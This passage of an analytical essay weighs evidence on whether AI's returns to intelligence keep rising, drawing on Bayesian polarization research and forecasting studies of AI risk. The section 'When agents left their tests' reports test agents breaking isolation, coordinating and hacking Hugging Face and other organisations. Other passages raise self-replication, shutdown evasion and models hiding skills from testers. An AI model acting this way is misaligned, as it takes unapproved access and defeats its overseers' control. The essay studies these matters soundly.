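*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

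Agency has increased enormously by one measure, but that measure mostly covers work that a computer can check. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but difficult when success is vague or takes months to appear. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours on software tasks can't necessarily manage a shop for that long.

### Has power increased with agency?

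The coding study gives proponents some support, because people released more software when their tools could work more independently. Autocomplete alone was associated with a 10 percent increase in releases, and all three generations of tools together with a 30 percent increase. But skeptics would expect this too, because returns to intelligence that eventually level off would still rise at first.

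Proponents have stronger evidence from inside Anthropic. In November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This is an effect on the company's final product, not just on the amount of code it writes. The GitHub study excluded software that companies use only internally, so it could have missed gains of this kind.

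The Anthropic result has weaknesses as evidence about power. A faster rise in a capability index is better evidence about whether AI can improve AI than about what else intelligence can achieve. METR found no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, which a skeptic would want to read. The estimate had also been changing quickly. Mowshowitz reports that it was at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. METR (2026) notes in its contribution to that document that Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the text.

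Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from company data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that real work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier than test tasks and that AI completes much shorter pieces of it. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to researchers building tests from tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong.

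If Naam is right, the forecasts that proponents built on METR's trend are too fast. But AI systems would also be worse agents than METR's numbers imply, which would strengthen proponents' argument that these systems' modest effect on the world is weak evidence about the returns to intelligence.

### An expiry date for the discount

Proponents' discount was easy to accept when AI systems could manage only a few minutes of work. It should weaken as agents improve, and at some point proponents should count AI's lack of power as evidence against their view. The natural threshold is a level of agency rather than a date, for instance when AI agents can complete month-long tasks half the time.

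A working month is about 160 hours, ten times the lower bound for Mythos Preview. At METR's trend of one doubling every four months, reaching that length would take about 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months from the spring of 2026. The discount would then stop applying around the middle of 2027 for software tasks, and later for work that depends on judgment.

No prominent proponent seems to have committed to such a point, though some have named dates for other things. Mowshowitz, for example, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. If that date passes without it, he could say that agents developed more slowly than expected and still believe that returns to intelligence are high. Forecasting when agents will arrive also doesn't commit a proponent to any conclusion if those agents achieve little.

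Skeptics have been a little more specific. Narayanan and Kapoor want to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They write that once agents reach those thresholds, their own claims about barriers outside the technology will face a much harder test. This comes close to accepting the proponents' reason for discounting present evidence. If agents haven't reached the thresholds yet, the slow spread of AI so far doesn't severely test anyone's theory.

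Proponents could still postpone the date indefinitely by raising the standard for agency from long tasks to open-ended tasks, and then to good judgment. METR's November results would give them a reason to raise it. That would be legitimate if they said in advance which abilities an agent needs, but adding a new one after each disappointing result would be suspicious.

### When agents left their tests

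Proponents cite today's systems just as readily when the results look alarming. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

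Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Dean Ball, who thinks the question of whether AI systems would break out of test environments and hack real targets was settled long ago. For proponents, the incidents show agents pursuing a goal by unapproved means and gaining access that nobody meant to give them. Such access is power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and no manager decided to grant it.

Skeptics can answer that the testers made the incidents possible. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and both companies had given their models hacking tasks. This is a fair reason not to treat the incidents as typical, but they are still evidence. People misconfigure things all the time, and one way for a clever agent to gain power is to find mistakes that others overlooked. We would also need to know how many similar tests ended without incident, since these cases, like the conquests of Mexico and Peru,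 became famous because the attackers succeeded.

A better objection is that hacking is an unusually favourable domain. It takes place entirely in software, an agent finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, and failed attempts usually have few consequences. Hundreds of copies can work at once without wages or offices. Hacking therefore shares several of the properties that make Go a closed world, although its targets are real and defenders can fight back. Success at hacking is weaker evidence that an AI could persuade voters or run an army.

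Suppose break-ins like these had an 80 percent chance of happening by now if returns to intelligence keep rising above the human level, and a 60 percent chance if returns flatten there. The likelihood ratio would be 1.33, and someone who began at even odds should become 57 percent confident that returns keep rising. Those percentages are guesses, but a skeptic who expects AI to become excellent at hacking already considered such break-ins likely, so the break-ins can't change that person's view much.

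The agents also didn't keep much of what they gained. METR's investigators thought the agents' main goal was to understand how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it realised they were probably its own. But OpenAI didn't realise this until July 20, a week after the attack, and agents with a more ambitious goal might have used that week differently.

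Both sides need to judge the break-ins and Luna's shop by the same standard. A proponent who treats AI systems as agents when citing the break-ins can't dismiss the shop just by saying that they aren't agents yet. A skeptic who treats the shop as a fair trial of what AI can do with money and staff can't call the break-ins meaningless because the conditions were artificial. The most plausible explanation is that agency depends on the domain, since Claude models were involved both in the dangerous breaches that Anthropic disclosed and in the shop, where the AI forgot its own rule about turning up on time.

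## When discounting evidence is reasonable

In all four objections, the critic accepts the observation but denies that its domain is representative of contests for power. Skeptics raise this objection to evidence from Go and from the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and proponents raise it to evidence from human careers and today's AI systems. How much weight someone gives an observation therefore depends on a separate belief about how well its domain represents those contests.

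### One win, two reasonable reactions

Suppose an AI system beats the best people by a wide margin in some domain. If returns to intelligence are high, the win had a probability of 0.9. If returns are low, the probability depends on the domain. It was 0.2 in a representative domain, where ability helps about as much as it does in the wider world, and 0.9 in an unrepresentative one, where skill decides everything. Suppose also that, before the result, knowing whether returns are high would not help anyone judge whether the domain is representative.

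Let s be someone's probability that the domain is representative. If returns are low, that person should give the win a probability of 0.2s + 0.9(1 − s), so the likelihood ratio in favour of high returns is

0.9 / (0.9 − 0.7s)

A proponent who gives the domain an 80 percent chance of being representative gets a ratio of 0.9/0.34, or about 2.6. A skeptic who gives it a 10 percent chance gets 0.9/0.83, or about 1.1. The two agree on every probability in the previous paragraph and differ only on s.

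If the skeptic began with a 10 percent belief in high returns, the win raises it to about 11 percent and cuts the skeptic's belief that the domain is representative from 10 percent to about 3 percent. The skeptic expected an AI to lose in a representative domain, so a win is a reason to think that the domain wasn't representative.

A proponent who began 80 percent confident that returns are high ends at 91 percent. The gap between the two people has grown from 70 percentage points to about 80, although both saw the same result and reasoned correctly.

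More wins in the same domain would not bring the proponent and the skeptic into agreement. The skeptic's belief in high returns would never pass 11 percent, however many wins there were, because an unrepresentative domain explains each win just as well. Evidence about whether the domain is representative would narrow the disagreement much more. If the skeptic had been certain from the start that the domain was representative, a single win would have raised their belief in high returns from 10 to 33 percent.

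If the AI had lost instead, the skeptic's belief in high returns would have fallen from 10 to 6 percent, and their belief that the domain was representative would have risen from 10 to 45 percent. A loss would have taught the skeptic more than the win did because they considered a win 84 percent likely. A proponent might call this uneven treatment cheating, but the skeptic settled on all the probabilities before the result. Weighted by how likely the two outcomes were, the skeptic's possible new beliefs average exactly 10 percent, which is where they started.

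In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst calls this balance the "martingale property" of Bayesian reasoning. People who follow Bayes' rule can't expect, on average, to become more confident in their own view. If they expected to, they should already be more confident.

### The death-penalty experiment

People don't usually fix their probabilities in advance. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence that supports their view at face value and examine other evidence critically, a tendency they called biased assimilation.

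The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) describes the experiment and reprints its results. The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The psychologists varied which research method went with which conclusion, so a difference in methods can't explain the results.

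| On scales from −8 to 8 | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done was the study that found deterrence? | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done was the study that found none? | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support after short summaries of both | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Reported change in support after details and criticisms of both | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Both groups of students had read the same evidence, and each reported moving further towards its original view. Most of the split appeared only after they had read criticisms of the studies. Every study had some flaw that could justify setting it aside, and the students evidently used the flaws in the study that contradicted their view.

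The bias in the ratings has replicated well. The appendix reports an exact replication with 118 people recruited online, who rated the studies in much the same way and also reported that their views moved apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation in four other studies.

The polarization finding has replicated less reliably, partly because it depends on asking people how far they think their opinions have moved. According to the appendix, no replication that compared opinions measured before and after people saw the evidence found that the groups had moved apart. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that genuine polarization happens after mixed evidence, but not often.

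The original experiment also gave everyone the same mixture of evidence, so it could not show what a different mixture would have done. In their replication, the political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018) randomly gave nearly 700 people different pairs of studies on the death penalty. Some pairs agreed, some conflicted, and some were inconclusive. Among both supporters and opponents, people given two studies finding that the death penalty reduces crime believed in deterrence more strongly, by about one point on a seven-point scale, than people given two studies finding that it increases crime. Across this and two other experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections, none of which changes a conclusion.

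People can therefore be unfair to unwelcome evidence and still learn from it, which is encouraging for the dispute over AI. But these volunteers read dry summaries of research, and Guess and Coppock suggest that opinions might still diverge where the two sides routinely insult each other. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, also report that recent studies have rarely observed polarization. Wippell, summarising their experiments, says that how people argue matters as well as the topic. Leading proponents and skeptics have defended their views in public for years, so they may find it harder to change their minds than survey participants do.

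### When moving apart is rational

Lord and his colleagues did not object to people trusting a study less because it contradicted what they already believed. Doubting a report of a miraculous cure, for example, is sensible. The "sin", in their view, was to use evidence already judged in light of a belief to strengthen that same belief.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can both be reasoning correctly when the same evidence moves their beliefs in opposite directions. In one example, two people glance at an unfinished game of chess and agree that White is winning. The one who believes Smith is playing White concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who believes Smith is playing Black concludes the opposite.

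They also build a model of the death-penalty experiment. Suppose a study has a 90 percent chance of reaching the right answer when most experts believe it, but only a 50 percent chance when most experts are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Alice is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder, and 80 percent sure that most experts think it doesn't. She then reads two studies that disagree.

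If the experts are right, one study supporting deterrence and one opposing it, in a given order, has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are wrong, it has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The disagreement suggests that the experts are wrong, and Alice already thought that they probably underrated the death penalty. Her likelihood ratio in favour of deterrence is

(0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09) / (0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 1.8

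Her belief in deterrence rises from 80 to 88 percent. Bob, who started with the reverse beliefs, falls from 20 to 12 percent. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that the Stanford students reasoned like this, not that they did.

They also ran an experiment in which 417 people diagnosed an imaginary patient from two contradictory test results. In one version, the result that went against the more likely diagnosis pointed to a rare disease, so participants had good reason to think it was a mistake. Among people who were reminded that the two tests couldn't both be accurate, 43 percent became more certain of their first diagnosis, compared with 22 percent in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain, although by Bayes' rule participants should have become more certain. People seem to discount evidence partly for good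 reasons, but not very reliably.

The proponent and the skeptic in the AI example can't move in opposite directions, as Alice and Bob did, because a win never counts against high returns, whatever the value of s. For views to polarize like that, the side assumption has to determine whether the evidence counts for or against a claim. Suppose an AI system scores badly on a test of dangerous skills. Someone who thinks the system did its best will take this as a sign of low ability, but someone who thinks very able systems hide their skills from testers might take it as a sign of high ability. Each new bad score could then push them further apart.

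Even if the right background belief can justify almost any reaction to evidence, some patterns of reaction remain indefensible. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst adds that on standard Bayesian assumptions, no background belief can make predictable polarization rational. Dorst thinks it can be rational, but only if we give up some of those assumptions. On the standard view, a proponent is making a mistake if they already know that next year's AI models will increase their worry however the models perform, and so is a skeptic who expects every new model to confirm that AI is overrated.

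### Hanson and Yudkowsky on abstractions

None of this determines what value of s to choose. Nobody has watched a superintelligent system compete for power, so people have to reason from general concepts that apply both to familiar cases and to that one. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts in late 2008 about which of these concepts to trust. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

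Hanson's rule, from his post "Test Near, Apply Far", is to try out a concept where there is plenty of data and rely on it in remote cases only if it has done well. He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools until it can take over the world's industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed a similar plan in 1962. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became extraordinarily productive. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He asked why a small group of AI minds should do better.

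Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from earlier ones in which something did take over the world, such as the arrival of human brains. His answer was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. Hanson had listed other factors that affect whether one competitor pulls ahead, including how quickly information leaks to rivals, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them. But Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AI systems would build on earlier successes more than human teams do.

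Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a reasonable complaint about the other's concepts. People can test Hanson's factors on many products, such as lawnmowers and mobile phones, but the designers of those products all had ordinary human brains. Yudkowsky's concept of recursivity covers the case that matters, but in 2008 he had so few examples of it that many different concepts fit them equally well. There is now more to test it on, because AI companies use AI to build AI. METR found that AI probably caused most of a recent doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress, which is evidence about recursivity that neither man had.

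In 2013 Yudkowsky recommended studying the mechanisms beneath a trend instead of comparing it with past events. The first nuclear pile shows why. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons from splitting uranium atoms emerge late, and the pile's output took as long as two minutes to double only because the chain reaction depended on these. If the other neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor at each step, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who kept adding uranium and trusted the graph of past output would have had no warning of this faster growth.

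The example supports both Yudkowsky's distrust of trends and Hanson's demand for testing. Enrico Fermi knew when to stop trusting the graph because he already understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky admits that nobody has a comparable understanding of minds. Without one, a person can suspect that a trend will break but can't say where.

### Curves that the past could refute

This is why Yudkowsky wants each side to state its return curve as a formula and give the mechanism that produces it, so that historical evidence can rule some formulas out. His examples concern self-improving AI systems, but the method works equally well for returns to intelligence.

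On one view, each equal gain in mental performance takes ten times as much work as the one before. If this were true of evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier human relative, to *Homo erectus*, assuming the two gains were about equal. It didn't, so Yudkowsky counts this as evidence against the view, though he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

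A defender could still argue that stronger selection hid the rising difficulty of further gains in intelligence. Philosophers such as Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that no observation tests a hypothesis alone, because some other assumption could always be at fault. A formula doesn't remove this problem, but stating its assumptions, such as a constant strength of selection, lets other people check them separately.

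Skeptics already have one such formula, the simplified version of Demirer and colleagues' model with its 26 percent cap. If releases doubled without more human effort, that version would be wrong. A proponent could publish a competing formula for how much a company's output should rise as its agents complete longer tasks.

### Three checks

The Bayesian example also suggests how to tell a fair discount from an excuse. Anyone may give s a low value, as long as they state it before the result. Someone who lowers s after the AI wins can bring the likelihood ratio as close to 1 as they like. The reason only has to be stated before the result it is used to discount, so an objection prompted by AlphaGo can still be a fair response to a later game.

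A discount should also **apply equally to welcome evidence**. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, ran two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. A critic who looks for flaws only in unwelcome results will find them mostly there, even if each flaw is real. To see what this does, suppose that an AI wins in one domain and loses in another, with the probabilities from the earlier example applying separately to each:

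| Belief that the domain is representative | Ratio for the win | Ratio for the loss | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in both | 2.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 10% in both | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 80% for the win, 10% for the loss | 2.65 | 0.59 | 1.56 |
| 10% for the win, 80% for the loss | 1.08 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Anyone who judges both domains alike should count this mixed record against high returns. If they started at even odds, they would end up with a 29 or 39 percent probability of high returns. Someone who trusts the win and discounts the loss would end up at 61 percent. One domain can be more representative than the other, but the reason for thinking so has to be something other than who won.

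Finally, a discount should **yield a new prediction**. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers kept the theory and blamed an unknown planet. This was more than an excuse because it implied where to look, and they found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its expected path, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein later explained the orbit by replacing Newton's theory of gravity. Both proposals passed this check, even though Vulcan turned out not to exist, because each predicted what observers should see.

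| Discount | Stated before the result? | Applied equally? | New prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games are closed worlds (skeptics) | Partly: it came after AlphaGo's wins but before the 2026 results on unfamiliar games | Not always: some skeptics cite people's wins against handicapped chess programs | Yes: AI's lead should shrink in long, noisy games that allow only one attempt |
| People cover too narrow a range (proponents) | Yes: a commenter made the argument in 2013, four years before Chollet's essay | No: Yudkowsky cites Kasparov's victory over thousands of people | Very little until AI is far above the human range |
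| Culture explains the human lead (skeptics) | Not for the lead itself, but yes for the tests on children and apes | Partly: skeptics credit culture with 10,000 years of growth that also required human brains | Yes: toddlers should beat apes mainly on social tasks, and they did |
| AI systems are not yet agents (proponents) | Partly: no prominent proponent seems to have said what level of agency would end it | No, when the same people cite the attack on Hugging Face | Yes: AI's power should grow as agents handle longer tasks |

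A discount can fail a check and still be correct. For example, proponents use the point that the shape of a curve is unknown above the human range inconsistently, but the point is true. The checks measure how much trust a discount deserves from people who don't already share its conclusion. The culture objection does best by that standard because researchers derived a prediction from it that succeeded, although the toddlers' age and the human experimenters leave some doubt.

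The closed-world objection leads to a clear prediction that hardly anyone has tested. It would be more convincing if skeptics also stopped citing chess when people win. The restricted-range objection is logically strong, but it lets proponents dismiss evidence from human lives without pointing to other evidence that could soon count against them.

The "not yet agents" objection is the easiest to fix. Proponents need to say what level of agency would make them drop the objection and how much power they would expect an agent at that level to gain. Without that prediction, they could keep their view even if a very capable agent achieved little.

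## Attempts by the two sides to agree on tests

Proponents and skeptics have tried together at least twice to work out what would change their minds. The more formal attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence should change their own. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a version later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Philip Tetlock, whose advice on forecasting Barak and Edelman cite, is a co-author.

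### Eight weeks of discussion

In 2022 the institute had run a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The two groups disagreed widely about AI at the start and still did at the end. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't spent enough time on the arguments.

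For the follow-up, the institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. To find the concerned group, it started with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions they might disagree on.

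The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. During the project, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent.

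Not all of this small movement came from debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32 percent among concerned participants and 1 percent among skeptics.

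Misunderstanding also does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. For example, both groups wrote that skeptics think killing everyone is hard and that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The participants knew which arguments they were rejecting, although they may not have fully appreciated them.

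Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey asking scholars whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34 percent described some change, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The comparison with the AI project is loose because some of those scholars had new studies of their own to argue over, while the AI project's participants were arguing about events decades away.

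### Scoring a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into precise yes-or-no questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that people spent about an hour on. Nearly all concerned events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

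Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. An event that would alarm everyone gets a low score if nobody thinks it will happen. In their example, someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 percent. If AI systems do this, the person's forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28 percent, so it must fall to 15.7 percent if they don't, because the two forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 20 percent.

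The score can be written in terms of uncertainty. For a forecast p, uncertainty is

H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100. If c is the chance of the event, and the forecast will become p₁ if it happens and p₀ if it doesn't, the value of the question is

H(p) − c·H(p₁) − (1 − c)·H(p₀)

In the example, with base-10 logarithms, uncertainty starts at 0.217 and the question should reduce it by about 0.0045, or 2 percent. The concerned group's best questions about events by 2030 were about as informative for its typical member.

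Expressing the score as a percentage of each person's initial uncertainty makes the two groups easier to compare, because someone who gives a probability of 0.1 percent is already almost certain and would learn little even from knowing the outcome. For each person, Rosenberg and colleagues picked out the question that would tell that person the most. The median concerned participant could expect the answer to remove about 5 percent of their uncertainty, and the median skeptic almost 10 percent.

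### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the answer to each question should narrow the gap within each pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best question by this measure asked whether ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation when operating "in the wild". This question or a ten-minute version of it should narrow the gap most for 49 of the 121 pairs.

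The table compares two examples. In the first, the pair is imaginary, and a question about explosive economic growth by 2030 works almost perfectly. The second uses two real participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, and the evaluators' question.

| Person | Risk of catastrophe now | Chance of a "yes" | Risk after a "yes" | Risk after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary skeptic | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
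| Imaginary concerned person | 40% | 44% | 90% | 0.7% |
| Blake, skeptic | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The imaginary pair disagree about whether the event will happen but agree about what it would mean, so the answer will remove nearly all their disagreement. Blake, by contrast, hardly reacts to either answer. A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine Blake's and Yael's estimates into a 22 percent chance of a "yes", which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. They report that the question should remove 5.35 percent of the disagreement, measured on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the reduction is slightly under 5 percent.

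Even that reduction depends on whose estimate of the event we use. By Yael's estimate of 31.5 percent, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. This reflects the martingale property that Dorst describes, under which Yael can't expect, on average, to become less worried. By Blake's estimate of 15 percent, it is 20.9 points. The question therefore narrows the expected gap only if a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks, and it does so by reassuring Yael.

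The group medians are similar. The median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold after a "yes", from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave a "yes" only a 1 percent chance. The median concerned participant gave a "yes" a 25 percent chance and would lower their estimate to 22.8 percent after a "no".

Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would show. Some concerned participants thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others found it reassuring that evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030. One skeptic pointed out that a model might have the three abilities only "in a very weak" form. If participants learned only that the answer was "yes", each could imagine the version that fits their existing view, which is one way rational people can come to disagree more.

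The question requires an evaluator to conclude that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, but that does not by itself establish that a model can do all three. Acquiring resources is the ability most relevant to the dispute over returns to intelligence, because Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep a capable system from gaining power. A model that could support itself without permission would be evidence against that view.

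### Economic growth and trusted colleagues

Among the questions about events by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. These are the median answers to some of the project's questions, with a "yes" and a "no" separated by a slash:

| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Later risk: concerned (yes / no) | Later risk: skeptics (yes / no) |
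|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI coding milestone by 2030 | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year, 2023–2030 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.50% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast of extinction reaches 5% by 2030 | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
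| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of risk by 2030 | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The columns are medians from different people, so the numbers in a row need not fit together exactly.

The skeptics were more optimistic than the people who feared AI about how it would do in coding and mathematics. This fits the earlier point that many skeptics expect AI to become very capable.

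Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. If three of the five researchers became much less worried, the concerned participants would too, but the median skeptic wouldn't change their view. Since the skeptics rarely expected this to happen, the median pair could expect the question to leave them further apart. It is reasonable to trust a colleague's judgment, because a respected researcher who changes position may well have learned something new. But when each side relies on its own experts, the two sides can't agree until those experts do.

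The median member of each group learned nothing from the question about 4 percent growth. Some participants noted that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and others saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe. Modest growth is also compatible with all three curves of returns to intelligence.

Economic growth above 15 percent in a single year would be far more informative. It would mean that something had overcome the bottlenecks that usually limit growth, and the two groups disagreed strongly about whether it would happen. For the concerned group, no other question was as informative, yet this one was also among the most likely to push the two groups further apart. One concerned participant reasoned that if humanity survived a year of such growth, AI had probably become superintelligent without killing anyone, which would be good news. A skeptic thought rapid growth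 might show that controls on AI were inadequate.

The project scored questions by how informative they were about catastrophe, not about returns to intelligence. Someone who expects AI systems to share human aims could learn that returns are extremely high and become no more worried. A good test of returns to intelligence can therefore be a poor crux for extinction. Nobody has yet run a similar project with returns to intelligence as the main question.

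### High ability without power

The participants' long-range forecasts come closest to such a test. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median estimate was 90 percent among skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. They also said when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among the concerned.

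The median skeptic seems to expect machines to out-think people at almost everything, and people to keep running the world for about 350 years after that. A belief that returns to intelligence flatten above the human level would explain this, but so would several other beliefs. For example, skeptics might think that AI will be only slightly more capable than people by 2100 and will take centuries to get much further. The two sides would then disagree about how fast AI's ability grows, not about what that ability can achieve. For this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the gap as an open question and asks when skeptics expect superintelligence to arrive.

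Some skeptics said that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The need for these complementary inputs might hold AI back for a long time, even if more intelligence always helped. Other skeptics expected very good but imperfect safeguards to keep AI under control.

The question is also ambiguous. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether people would count as "displaced" by AI if they followed the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into artificial minds. It would be clearer to ask how much power an AI would gain at a stated level of ability, so that answers didn't depend on when people expected AI to reach that level.

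The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause at least one of three very bad outcomes within the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being. The concerned group gave 40 percent. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was more than 200 to 1 for catastrophe by 2100, but only 4 to 3 for this wider range of harms over a longer period. Much of the dispute may therefore be about the short run, before an AI could acquire the other things it needs.

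Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to how people reason. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. This difference can greatly affect a forecast. If catastrophe requires six things to happen, its overall chance is 26 percent when each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, but 0.14 percent when each has a one in three chance. Those results are close to the two groups' forecasts, though no participant is known to have used these numbers.

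Yael and others turned this reasoning around by arguing that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires six successes, each with an 80 percent chance, its probability is 26 percent. So people also have to decide which outcome to treat as the default. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. This is the same kind of comparison that proponents make when they cite chimpanzees.

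### How earlier forecasts turned out

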